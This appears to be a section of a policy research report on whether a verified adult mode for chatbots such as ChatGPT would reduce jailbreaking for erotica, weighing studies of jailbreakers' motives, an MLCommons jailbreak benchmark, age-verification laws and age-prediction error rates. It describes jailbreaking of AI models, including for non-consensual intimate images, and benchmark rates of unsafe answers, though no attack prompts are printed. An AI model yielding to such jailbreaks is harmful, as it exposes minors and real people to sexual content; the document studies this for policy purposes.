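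Companionship may well be in greater demand than sexual content, at least in public discussion. *Me and My Bot* (2026) studied Reddit communities for users of AI companions and found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8 per cent of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Private use could be very different, because some of these forums prohibit explicit posts and people may prefer not to discuss their sex lives with strangers.

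A text-only mode would also not meet demand for sexual images, even of fictional adults, or for content that is always prohibited. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied online communities that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent. In a thread created for this purpose on the message board 4chan, users prominently discussed jailbroken general-purpose models. These users are jailbreaking for sexual content that no adult mode would allow.

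### Curiosity, challenge and status

Some people jailbreak because they enjoy it. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the models might do and wanted to expose their weaknesses. Some hoped it would lead to a job, and many mentioned recognition from others. One had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw.

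Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues described games in which they tried to make a model give a drug recipe, suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. None of the games the study lists was about getting erotica, so an adult mode would give these people very little. Pornographic output came up instead as a risk, for example when a children's product might produce it.

The study can't show how common such people are. The researchers approached the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to recommend others. Someone who jailbreaks a model for a love scene and tells nobody would not have been in that network. WildChat has the opposite bias, because it recorded anonymous use and counted only prompts that many people copied. The study may describe enthusiasts who invent and publicise jailbreaks, while WildChat may describe a larger, quieter group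 that uses them.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a later collection of 609 test prompts, draws on conversations with a social chatbot that members of a Korean online community had posted. The users had mixed motives, trying to start sexual exchanges, to "tame" the chatbot, and to test or game it. Posting the results also gave them an audience. Such users may find a chatbot that agrees at once less interesting than one they have to persuade.

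Grosse and Ebert's survey is less skewed towards enthusiasts, but they asked people why they tried to get round a refusal, not what they were trying to get. Someone who answered "entertainment" could have wanted erotica or a rude poem. One respondent mentioned a gory scene in a book they were writing with AI help. An adult mode that allowed only sexual content would not help writers with that kind of request.

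### When jailbreaks make no difference

If a model writes erotica when simply asked, nobody needs a jailbreak to get it. A benchmark published in October 2026 by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, often write it on request.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each request first in its plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. A group of language models judged whether each answer broke MLCommons' safety standard.

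| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Sexual content had the highest rate for plain requests and was the only hazard for which jailbreaks did not raise the rate. The models had refused most plain requests about weapons and violent crime, so jailbreaks had many refusals to overcome there, whereas the models had refused plain sexual requests less often.

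The small drop in unsafe answers to sexual requests under jailbreaking is probably noise, because it amounts to only five answers out of 192. Without jailbreaks, eight models each answered 24 requests, and 39 of the answers were unsafe. At the jailbreak rate, 34 would have been.

The levels are uncertain too. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers and missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of the benchmark's answers for every hazard. It flagged far fewer, so its error rate there must have been lower, but nobody knows by how much, or whether it was the same for plain and jailbroken requests.

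How the researchers chose the prompts also affects the result. They tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept only those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. From these they favoured the prompts that most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers picked the final 24 for each hazard. The 20 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often an ordinary request for erotica succeeds. But they used the same procedure for every hazard, so the contrast between sexual content and weapons is more informative than either figure alone.

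MLCommons did not break down each model's results by hazard, so the 39 unsafe answers could have come from most of the models or from two or three permissive ones. The test also used single messages, whereas role-play usually builds over many turns. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* describes a small group of Reddit users who complained that Character.AI's chatbots often steered conversations into sexual and romantic role-play, which a single-message test would miss.

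The benchmark fits the pattern in WildChat, where sexual messages far outnumbered uses of the famous erotic jailbreaks. It supports the idea that people stop needing jailbreaks once a model does what they ask. It also implies that *a* depends heavily on the service. People who want erotica can just ask for it on a permissive service, so those still jailbreaking mostly want something else. Erotica could account for much of the jailbreaking on a strict service, unless the people who want it have already left for a more permissive one.

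The benchmark did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and there is little comparable research on such services. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared how four prominent models responded to sexual requests and described systematic work on the subject as scarce.

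## Whether adults would use the permitted route

An adult mode can reduce jailbreaking for erotica only if the people who jailbreak switch to it, and premise 2 of the argument is that they would. OpenAI shelved the feature that could have tested this on ChatGPT, so the closest measurements come from pornography websites, many of which have started to check visitors' ages or turn them away since 2023.

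### Substitution and displacement

Substitution happens when people use the permitted route instead of jailbreaking. For example, someone who used to trick a chatbot into writing a love scene verifies their age and asks for one. Displacement happens when people respond to a block, or to a condition such as an age check, by moving to another service or evading the obstacle. An adult who refuses to upload a passport may download an uncensored model or keep jailbreaking the chatbot.

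A provider that only counted jailbreaks could mistake displacement for substitution, because the count also falls when people leave.

| What people who jailbreak for erotica do | Jailbreak attempts on the service | Their use of adult mode | Their use of other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to adult mode | Fall | Rises | Same or lower |
| Move to another service | Fall | None | Rises |
| Keep jailbreaking | No change | None | No change |

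To find out whether jailbreakers had switched to adult mode, the provider would need to track the accounts that had used erotic jailbreaks and see whether they verified, became inactive or kept jailbreaking. High use of adult mode wouldn't be enough evidence, because most of it might come from people who had never jailbroken anything.

### What Americans did when Pornhub blocked them

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a lot of adult content to verify visitors' ages, and more than 20 other states followed. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google Trends data to estimate how these laws changed what people searched for. Their method, synthetic control, compares a state that has passed a law with a weighted mix of states that haven't, chosen so that the mix's search trends matched the state's before the law. Any difference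 after the law is the estimated effect.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and preferred method in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result later. They also repeated the analysis with many other reasonable methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports that the results were consistent with the hypotheses across 3,200 estimates.

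| Searches for | Change three months after the law |
|---|---|
| The largest site that complied | −51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so people can use one to avoid a restriction that applies only in one state.

These percentages don't show that nearly everyone who left the complying site went to its rival. Each is relative to that site's own starting level, and Google Trends reports searches on a scale of 0 to 100, not as a count. People may also search for a site more often when it is new to them. Because Google works out a searcher's location from their internet address, anyone who turns on a VPN disappears from their home state's figures.

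*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using browsing records. The records come from Comscore, a measurement firm that tracks which sites a changing panel of about 550,000 American adults visit, even when they use a VPN. The study compares devices in states where Pornhub, the largest adult site, shut off access with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before the shutdown to eight weeks after.

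For every 100 hours people had been spending on the 25 biggest adult sites, about 50 went to sites that never complied with the laws, so those hours were unaffected. Of the 50 hours on sites that did comply, 30 continued, 10 moved to non-complying sites and 10 stopped. Brown and colleagues couldn't observe VPN use directly, but they attribute the 30 hours to VPNs because people kept spending time on sites that were supposed to be closed to them. They call the move to non-complying sites "substitution", although it is displacement by the definitions above.

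Neither study measures how many adults will verify their age, because Pornhub blocked everyone in nearly all the states with these laws. The studies mostly measure how people react to losing all access to a service they like, which is closer to a ban on erotica in ChatGPT than to an adult mode.

Read that way, the results are quite encouraging for premise 2. People kept up about 59 per cent of the time they had spent on complying sites by evading the block, and moved only about 21 per cent to rivals, although the rivals were free and open. Many evidently preferred getting round an obstacle to giving up the site they were used to. People who jailbreak ChatGPT when they could use a more permissive chatbot may have the same preference, which would give them good reason to welcome a permitted route.

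But a VPN is much easier to use than most jailbreaks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a test of 154 adult websites under European rules, found only one that appeared to detect and block VPNs. Jailbreaks often fail, and providers patch them. If evasion had been that unreliable for Pornhub's users, more of them would probably have moved or given up.

The Comscore panel also leaves out private browsing, and 87 per cent of its devices are desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The study is therefore least informative about the most secretive users, who may be the least willing to verify their age.

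### What happened in Britain, where sites offered a check

Britain is a better test of whether adults will verify, because its biggest pornography sites offered visitors an age check when new duties under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) reports that people completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December, 23 times as many as in the previous half-year. Those services included social media and dating apps as well as pornography sites, and one person could complete several checks, so the figure doesn't show how many adults verified to see pornography.

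When adult sites introduced age checks, many people clearly did not complete them. Ofcom estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, while daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. In a smaller group of 58 pornography sites, average traffic fell sharply on those that had introduced checks and stayed about level on those that hadn't. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000.

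*Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, found that 45 per cent of British pornography users had visited sites that didn't comply with age-verification rules. Nearly half of respondents said they now watched less pornography.

Ofcom doesn't report what share of adults completed an age check when they met one, but traffic figures give a rough idea. Pornhub said its British visitors fell by 77 per cent, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Its parent company, Aylo, has said that traffic fell by 80 per cent in Louisiana, where Pornhub offered a check instead of blocking the state. These figures probably exaggerate how many adults refused, since some users switched on a VPN and now appear to be elsewhere, and some of the missing visitors were children.

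The Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Online Age Verification Is Not the Same as ‘Flashing Your ID’* (2024) gives much lower completion rates. One adult platform, JustForFans, said fewer than 5 per cent of visitors were willing to finish the check, and French research put willingness at 1.7 per cent. The foundation campaigns against age-verification laws and took both figures second-hand, from a newspaper and a recorded talk, so they deserve less weight than Ofcom's data.

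Pornhub kept 23 per cent of its British visitors. Suppose, only as an illustration, that adults who verify make the same share of the attempts counted in *v*, so that *v* is 0.23. In the modest case worked out earlier, where *v* was one half, jailbreaking fell by 7 per cent. With *v* at 0.23 and everything else unchanged, it falls by about half of one per cent. In the favourable case, it falls by about 15 per cent instead of 52.

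This may be too pessimistic. In Ofcom's report, one service provider said its revenue had stayed stable despite a loss of traffic because the remaining users were more engaged. If heavy users are more willing to verify than casual ones, verified adults will account for a larger share of attempts than of users. People who used erotic jailbreaks in WildChat also returned to them unusually often.

404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub* reported that Pornhub's owner, Aylo, decided after six months of age checks to close its sites to many British users from 2 February 2026. People who had already verified their age would keep access.

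### How a chatbot differs from a pornography site

The laws added an age check to sites that were already open, so a pornography user who refuses it loses access. An adult mode would unlock content that was blocked, so a ChatGPT user who refuses the check would still have the ChatGPT they had before. Pornhub's losses therefore don't show how many users OpenAI would lose, though people's unwillingness to prove their age may carry over.

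Adults may be more likely to verify their age for a chatbot than for a porn site. People who dislike Pornhub's check can find an unchecked site with one search and watch much the same thing, whereas those who dislike ChatGPT's have to settle for a different model or rely on a jailbreak that may stop working or get their account banned.

VPNs would also be less useful for avoiding an AI provider's age check. Most pornography sites check ages only where the law requires it, and only two of the 154 sites in *X-rated Compliance Theater* checked visitors regardless of their apparent location. An AI provider could tie the check to the account and require it everywhere. An adult who would have used a VPN on Pornhub would then have to choose between verifying, jailbreaking and leaving.

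Habit, however, favors continued jailbreaking. Pornhub's users had to change their behavior when it introduced age checks, because they could no longer use the site as before. People who already jailbreak for erotica have a method that works at least some of the time, and an adult mode wouldn't block it. They can carry on without proving their age.

A provider could push adults towards the permitted route by making erotic jailbreaks harder when it starts allowing erotica. This would probably work better than permission alone, but nobody could then tell how much of any fall in jailbreaking came from the permission and how much from the tougher safeguards. The safeguards alone might have given the provider most of the benefit.

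Reluctance to verify would also matter less if age prediction let most adults in without a document, because only those the system misjudged or couldn't classify would need to verify.

### Why adults refuse

Ofcom surveyed people who had used pornography online. Among current users who had chosen not to prove their age, 96 per cent had concerns about personal data. Among those who had given up pornography because they were worried about proving their age, 76 per cent didn't want to share personal information with such sites, and 71 per cent distrusted the outside companies that carry out the checks. These people had already refused or given up, so the figures help explain their decisions but don't measure how many adults in general would refuse.

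Adults' fears about submitting identity documents are reasonable. In October 2025, Discord, a chat platform, disclosed a breach at 5CA, its customer service contractor. According to Ofcom's report, the breach may have exposed photos of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. 5CA used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Adults whom OpenAI's age prediction had mistaken for minors would have been in a similar position to those users.

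Sexual role-play chats add a further risk because they can reveal more than a viewing history. They contain users' own words, perhaps including the name of a colleague or a fantasy they have never told their partner. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation points out that hackers stole more than 200 million records about Pornhub's premium users at the end of 2025, including their searches and what they had watched. It also cites the 2015 hack of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, after which criminals are thought to have extorted money from thousands of users.

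A provider can reduce the risk to documents by using an age check that reveals very little about the user. In Louisiana, Pornhub relied on LA Wallet, the state's digital licence app. The site gives the visitor a code to enter in the app, and the visitor shares only whether they are 18 or over. Government Technology reported that LA Wallet had completed more than 2.9 million remote age checks, although its developer couldn't say how many were for adult sites.

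British users also seem to prefer less intrusive checks. Facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from their face, made up 68 per cent of completed checks on the pornography sites Ofcom analysed. One company offered five methods but not facial age estimation, and 55 per cent of its users chose an estimate based on their email address. Eight in ten people in Ofcom's survey said they were uncomfortable using a credit card check for pornography. An adult mode that accepted a face scan would therefore probably attract more people than one that required a passport.

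Even with a discreet check, conversations can still be linked to the person, because the provider stores them under an account that often has an email address and a payment card attached. Anyone who jailbreaks for erotica while logged in has already accepted that risk, and may have increased it, because safeguards can flag a forbidden conversation for a human reviewer. For these people, verifying adds the risk of a leaked document but could make it less likely that a stranger reads their stories. A provider that wanted them to switch would do well to promise this added privacy explicitly, if it could still monitor for content that is always prohibited.

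### AI Dungeon

AI services have changed their rules on sexual content before, and AI Dungeon is the best-documented case. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 (Wired, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, 2021). Players typed what their character did, and a model from OpenAI wrote what happened next.

In early 2021, Latitude learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI changed its policy to forbid such material. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked lawful sex and fantasy violence, or build its own very quickly. It built its own and admits that the result was poor. The filter blocked innocent stories, and an automated system wrongly banned some players. Both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained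 unsafe material, so the model sometimes wrote unsafe text itself, and some players lost their accounts over it.

GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* quotes Steven Adler, who saw the same events from OpenAI's side, as saying that "an uncomfortable amount of this traffic was devolving into all sorts of sexual fantasies". OpenAI then prohibited all erotic uses of its models. Adler's essay *Moral hazard* explains that the company did so because it had seen signs that users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots and had no good way to measure or manage erotic use, not because it thought erotica was bad in itself. The ban wasn't a response to jailbreaking, though it later gave people a reason to try it.

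Players were furious, and one quoted by TechSpot complained of "massive privacy violations" and a broken filter. Latitude's staff had been reading players' private stories to enforce the rules, a practice the company stopped in August 2021. Some players left for rivals such as NovelAI, which opened that summer, and Latitude later changed its main AI provider. These departures look like displacement, but the evidence is limited to complaints and anecdotes. Nobody seems to have published a count of the players who left, or of those who stayed and tried to get past the filter.

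AI Dungeon is still a useful warning about the design of an adult mode. Its filter was meant to stop content that is always prohibited, but it also blocked lawful stories and drove away people who wanted them. Verified adults whose permitted stories are often wrongly refused would have the same reason to leave or start jailbreaking again.

### Character.AI and ChatGPT in spring 2025

Some of the Reddit users studied in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* asked one another how to get past Character.AI's filter, which is more direct evidence of interest in jailbreaking. But the paper examined what people said about role-play, and didn't count jailbreak attempts or follow users who left for other companion apps. It shows that refusals frustrate people, but because it didn't cover a switch to a permitted route, it doesn't show whether permission would satisfy them.

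The Model Spec of February 2025 was potentially a very good test of premise 2. It allowed some erotica without making users verify their age, so if people jailbreak mainly because of refusals, erotic jailbreaking should have fallen that spring. OpenAI could have checked this in its own records, but it hasn't published a comparison, and no outside researcher appears to have made one.

Public evidence suggests that many users remained dissatisfied. Eight months later, Altman was still describing ChatGPT as restrictive, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought his announcement was partly a signal to users who were "demanding this thing". People can switch to a permitted route only if it works reliably and they know about it. The model may have kept refusing much of what the new rules allowed. Users may also not have known that the rules had changed, in which case they would have kept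 pasting in the same jailbreaks.

### If uncensored models already exist

Adults can already download an open-weight model that writes sexual content on request, as some of those MLCommons tested seemed to do. Sceptics can point out that people still jailbreak the leading chatbots. If free, uncensored models haven't stopped them, it isn't obvious why an adult mode would.

The usual reply is that users want the better model. People still jailbreaking ChatGPT presumably don't find open models good enough, or they would have left already. They might want less repetitive prose, or a model that remembers the plot of a long story. An open model can't give them this, but a permitted route on ChatGPT could, since it would offer the same model without the refusals. The American browsing data fits this reply. Pornhub's users also had free alternatives, but most of the time they spent on the blocked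 sites continued after the block.

Users may prefer ChatGPT to an open model for reasons other than quality. Running a good open model at home takes a powerful computer and some technical skill, and many people already pay for ChatGPT. Others are attached to a particular model. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, users campaigned to get the old model back, and members of the "#keep4o" movement told Fortune they worried that the company was moving them to GPT-5 without their consent. The campaign wasn't mainly about erotica, but it shows that some users want a specific model, which isn't always the newest.

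This reply supports only an adult mode that writes well. If a provider ran it on a cheaper model, or trained it to be so cautious that it cut every scene short, people who cared about quality would still have a reason to jailbreak the main model. The mild erotica OpenAI had planned might have satisfied some users and left others with the same reason to jailbreak.

The reply also implies that adults who won't verify will probably go on jailbreaking, because the more they prefer the leading model, the less likely they are to leave for an open one. The same preference makes adults who are willing to prove their age more likely to use the permitted route instead of jailbreaking. A good uncensored rival, whether an open model or a permissive service such as Grok, is useful to the provider because it gives adults who won't verify somewhere else to go.

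Researchers could test the reply without waiting for a provider to launch an adult mode. If people jailbreak leading models for erotica because open models write badly, erotic jailbreaking should fall whenever a much better open model comes out, even if the leading providers change nothing. If it doesn't fall, convenience, habit or the pleasure of beating the filter probably matters more than writing quality.

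## Whether age checks can keep minors out

A stricter age check stops more minors, but it also stops more of the adults whose jailbreaking the provider hopes to end by permitting adult content. OpenAI has been predicting the ages of ChatGPT's users since January 2026, though without offering an adult mode, so there is some evidence of how well age prediction works.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

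ChatGPT first relies on the age people give. Anyone who says they are between 13 and 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted version launched on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

Because many minors lie about their age, ChatGPT makes its own estimate. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals it uses: the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The estimate can override a stated date of birth. It can also change, so someone who has had the adult version for months may be moved to the teenage one.

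An adult moved by mistake gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it takes an ID, it checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the images, which Persona deletes within seven days.

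OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after its user verifies their age. This spares adults who dislike being profiled, but if a 15-year-old gets through Persona's check or takes over an older sibling's verified account, OpenAI is no longer running the system that might have detected them.

Verifying your age doesn't currently unlock erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for the models behind ChatGPT, describes an extra safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age. People who verify today mostly want to leave the teenage version, so even if OpenAI published how many do, that number would be a poor guide to how many would verify for an adult mode.

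### The two errors

An age check can misclassify a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor. A provider can nearly always reduce one of these errors by allowing more of the other.

Suppose the system estimates the chance that each account belongs to someone under 18, and the provider restricts every account whose estimate is above some threshold. A high threshold restricts only accounts that look very young, so it affects few adults but misses many older teenagers. Lowering it to catch more teenagers also restricts many more adults.

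The table shows how this could work for a service with 100 million users under 18 and 1.1 billion adults, roughly the size of ChatGPT's weekly audience. The error rates are invented, except for the 12 per cent in the second row, which is the rate reported for OpenAI's system.

| Restrict the account if the chance of being under 18 is at least | Minors accepted as adults | Adults treated as minors |
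|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% (20 million) | 0.3% (3.3 million) |
| 50% | 12% (12 million) | 1% (11 million) |
| 20% | 5% (5 million) | 3% (33 million) |
| 10% | 2% (2 million) | 5% (55 million) |

Each step down the table restricts more adults for each additional minor caught. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 per cent catches 8 million more minors and restricts about as many additional adults. Lowering it from 20 to 10 per cent catches only 3 million more minors and restricts another 22 million adults, about seven for each minor. Adults so outnumber minors that even a small error rate among adults affects millions of people.

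ChatGPT defaults to the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age, because OpenAI would rather restrict an adult than miss a minor. In an October safety document, OpenAI (2025) applied the same policy to cases where it has incomplete information. This policy corresponds to a low threshold, near the bottom of the table.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported during the global rollout that ChatGPT was putting adults into the teenage version, and that some of them saw the process for getting out of it as an invasion of privacy. The report doesn't say how many adults were affected.

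### The 12 per cent figure

The best-known measurement of OpenAI's age prediction comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the system "at times" classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, takes the same figure from the same report, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI hasn't published the test, and it isn't clear who was in it, how old they were or where the threshold was.

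Other outlets reported an error rate of about 10 per cent, and the difference seems to come from rounding and retelling. Business Today (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, put the rate at "over 10%", and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put it at more than 10 per cent, both of which are compatible with 12 per cent. The Next Web (2026) changed this to "approximately 10 per cent" and added that roughly one in ten users could be misclassified.

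That last step changes the meaning, because the Journal's figure is a share of minors, not of all users. One in ten users would be 120 million people on a service with 1.2 billion, most of them adults. Nothing in the other reports suggests errors on that scale.

The Journal also reported that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the system mistook 12 per cent of them for adults, that would be 12 million people, which led to the headlines about millions of teenagers with access to erotic chats. The wrongful restriction of adults has had less attention. At a hypothetical error rate of 1 per cent, the system would wrongly restrict 11 million of 1.1 billion adults.

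With those numbers, ChatGPT would restrict 88 million minors and 11 million adults, so 1 in 9 people in the teenage version would be an adult. Only about 1 in 90 of the people it accepted as adults would be a minor. The system can therefore look quite accurate to someone who checks the adult accounts, even if it looks quite poor to a parent, who cares about the chance that it recognises their child.

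However, 12 million is not an estimate of how many minors would have used adult mode. For one thing, it assumes that age prediction would have been the only barrier. If OpenAI had kept the verification step planned in ChatGPT's app code, as Business Today thought likely, minors misclassified as adults would still have had to pass Persona's check. As an illustration with made-up rates, if 10% of the 12 million had tried and 5% of those had passed, 60,000 would have got in, which is still a lot of children but a two-hundredth of the headline figure.

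The calculation also doesn't account for differences in age among minors. A 17-year-old writes more like an adult than a 13-year-old does, so older teenagers are probably overrepresented in the 12 million. As an account builds up a history, the system may identify a teenager it missed earlier, but repeated predictions also give it more chances to mistake an adult for a minor.

The figure of 12 million is too low, partly because it excludes minors whom the system correctly identifies but who then get through the appeal. The count of 100 million must be an estimate, since some minors claim to be adults. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still improving the system's accuracy, so the error rate may well have fallen since, but it hasn't published a newer one.

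### Estimating age from a face

If adult mode had required verification, keeping minors out would have depended heavily on Persona's selfie check. Outsiders have tested software that estimates age from a face, which is an advantage over OpenAI's age prediction.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for six age-estimation algorithms in May 2024. On the same set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

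An average error of three years is a serious problem at age 18, though it is impressive for a guess from one photograph. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.1 years, and the software is as likely to guess too high as too low. The next table shows how many people of each age would pass if the software accepted everyone who looked at least 18, or only those who looked at least 25.

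| Actual age | Pass if they must look 18 | Pass if they must look 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 21 | 78% | 15% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The curve is a simplification, and newer software is probably more accurate. But the pattern explains why face checks often use a buffer, accepting people without a document only if they look several years over the age limit. The buffer keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds. It also means that 85 per cent of 21-year-olds have to provide a document such as a passport, and many adults who would take a selfie won't upload a document.

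Australia's government commissioned a broader test, the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025 on more than 60 products. It concluded that age assurance could work privately and effectively, but that no single method suited every case. Face estimation needed a buffer of two or three years around the age limit and was less reliable for some groups, including people with darker skin. A provider that relied on face estimation would wrongly refuse some groups of adults more often than others, which would give those adults more reason to jailbreak.

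These trials mostly measure how often the software misjudges the age of people who show their own faces. Some users also cheat. In July 2025, soon after Discord introduced face checks in Britain, users found that its check would accept the face of a video-game character. Suppliers can fix weaknesses like this, much as AI providers patch jailbreaks, but they can do much less about an adult who passes the check and then gives the account to a minor.

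A document check with a matching selfie is harder to cheat than a selfie alone, and it doesn't rely on estimating age from facial features. A provider whose top priority was keeping minors out would require this check from everyone. It would then lose most of the adults who are unwilling to hand over a document, and *v* in the formula, the share of relevant attempts that comes from adults who verify, could become very small.

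### What the law requires

The law partly decides how strict a provider can be, and it often treats written erotica more leniently than images.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography, including AI-generated pornography, to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom's guidance lists methods that can qualify, such as facial age estimation and photo ID matching. Ticking a box doesn't qualify, and predicting age from chat topics and hours of use isn't on the list. As passed, however, the Act doesn't apply this requirement to pornography that consists only of text. OpenAI's planned text-only mode might therefore have been exempt, while a version with images would have needed a much stricter check than the one ChatGPT now runs by default.

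The American state laws that led Pornhub to block visitors generally apply to websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025. A general chatbot would probably fall below that share even with an adult mode, though a companion app built for erotica might not. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for users the operators know to be minors. The law doesn't require operators to check anyone's age, but a company that predicts its users' ages might find it harder to argue that it didn't know a user was a minor.

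Australia's rules go furthest of the three. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 explicitly cover AI companion chatbots and require services that offer sexually explicit material to check that users are adults.

OpenAI already treats some users differently by country. According to its help page, some accounts receive a separate "required age-verification notice" with a deadline, and Persona may require both a selfie and a document in Italy. If OpenAI had offered an adult mode worldwide, the age checks, and therefore the effects on jailbreaking, would probably have varied from place to place.

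### What happens to a teenager whom ChatGPT recognises

Sorting users correctly by age protects minors only if the version they get refuses what it should. According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT for Teens blocks romantic and sexual role-play, should not encourage emotional dependence, and reminds users to take breaks. Constantin reported that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model also shouldn't call itself a friend.

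Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested these promises. Its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 7 October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The assessment drew on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. The institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer something safer.

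Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that ChatGPT failed on three of the five severe harms the institute treats as red lines, because of how it responded to young users in crisis. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that the new version wasn't "acting that differently" from the old one in alerting parents, behaving like a friend and helping with schoolwork (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work.

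The refusal of explicit sexual role-play, though, was one of the protections that worked. The most damaging findings concern crises and emotional attachment, similar to the worries OpenAI's advisers had about adults. These findings give little reason to think that teenagers who ask the restricted version for erotica usually get it.

These tests can't show how often age prediction misses a teenager, because they used accounts linked to a parent, which ChatGPT restricts without having to predict the user's age. They examined only what teenagers can access once those restrictions are on.

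The results of OpenAI's own tests of sexual content for users under 18 are also encouraging. The GPT-5.6 system card introduced these tests in August 2026. They use some of the hardest examples from real conversations, including deliberate attempts to get round the rules, and a higher score means the model followed the standards for teenagers more closely. On sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.971 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984. Luna is the smaller of the two models in the card and apparently the default for people who don't pay, a group that probably includes most teenagers.

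OpenAI warned in August that the tests concentrate on difficult and rare cases, so the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Luna's score therefore doesn't mean that 1.6 per cent of teenagers' requests for erotica succeed. OpenAI also said that it runs its tests of forbidden content on the model without the other safeguards that ChatGPT has in production.

The tests are also an imprecise way to compare models. GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, scored 0.888 on the same category, 0.096 below GPT-5.6 Luna. But OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the GPT-5.6 models and the GPT-5.5 versions it had tested, so even a gap that large could be due to chance.

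OpenAI describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as applying limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A new release can also be worse at refusing sexual content. In the August card's general tests of forbidden sexual content, which aren't specific to teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914, significantly below the 0.970 of the model it replaced. A provider would therefore need to retest an adult mode whenever it changed the underlying model.

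### From the prompt to the age gate

If OpenAI bans erotica for all ChatGPT users, a 16-year-old who wants it from ChatGPT has to jailbreak the model, as an adult does. With an adult mode, the teenager could instead try to get OpenAI to accept them as an adult.

Getting past the age check may be more attractive to teenagers than jailbreaking. Jailbreaks are unreliable, but once someone passes ChatGPT's age verification, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account, and with an adult mode the model would write erotica when asked. If the refusals in the teenage version hold up as well as Common Sense Media found, the age check becomes the weaker barrier, and teenagers who try to get around the restrictions will try it first.

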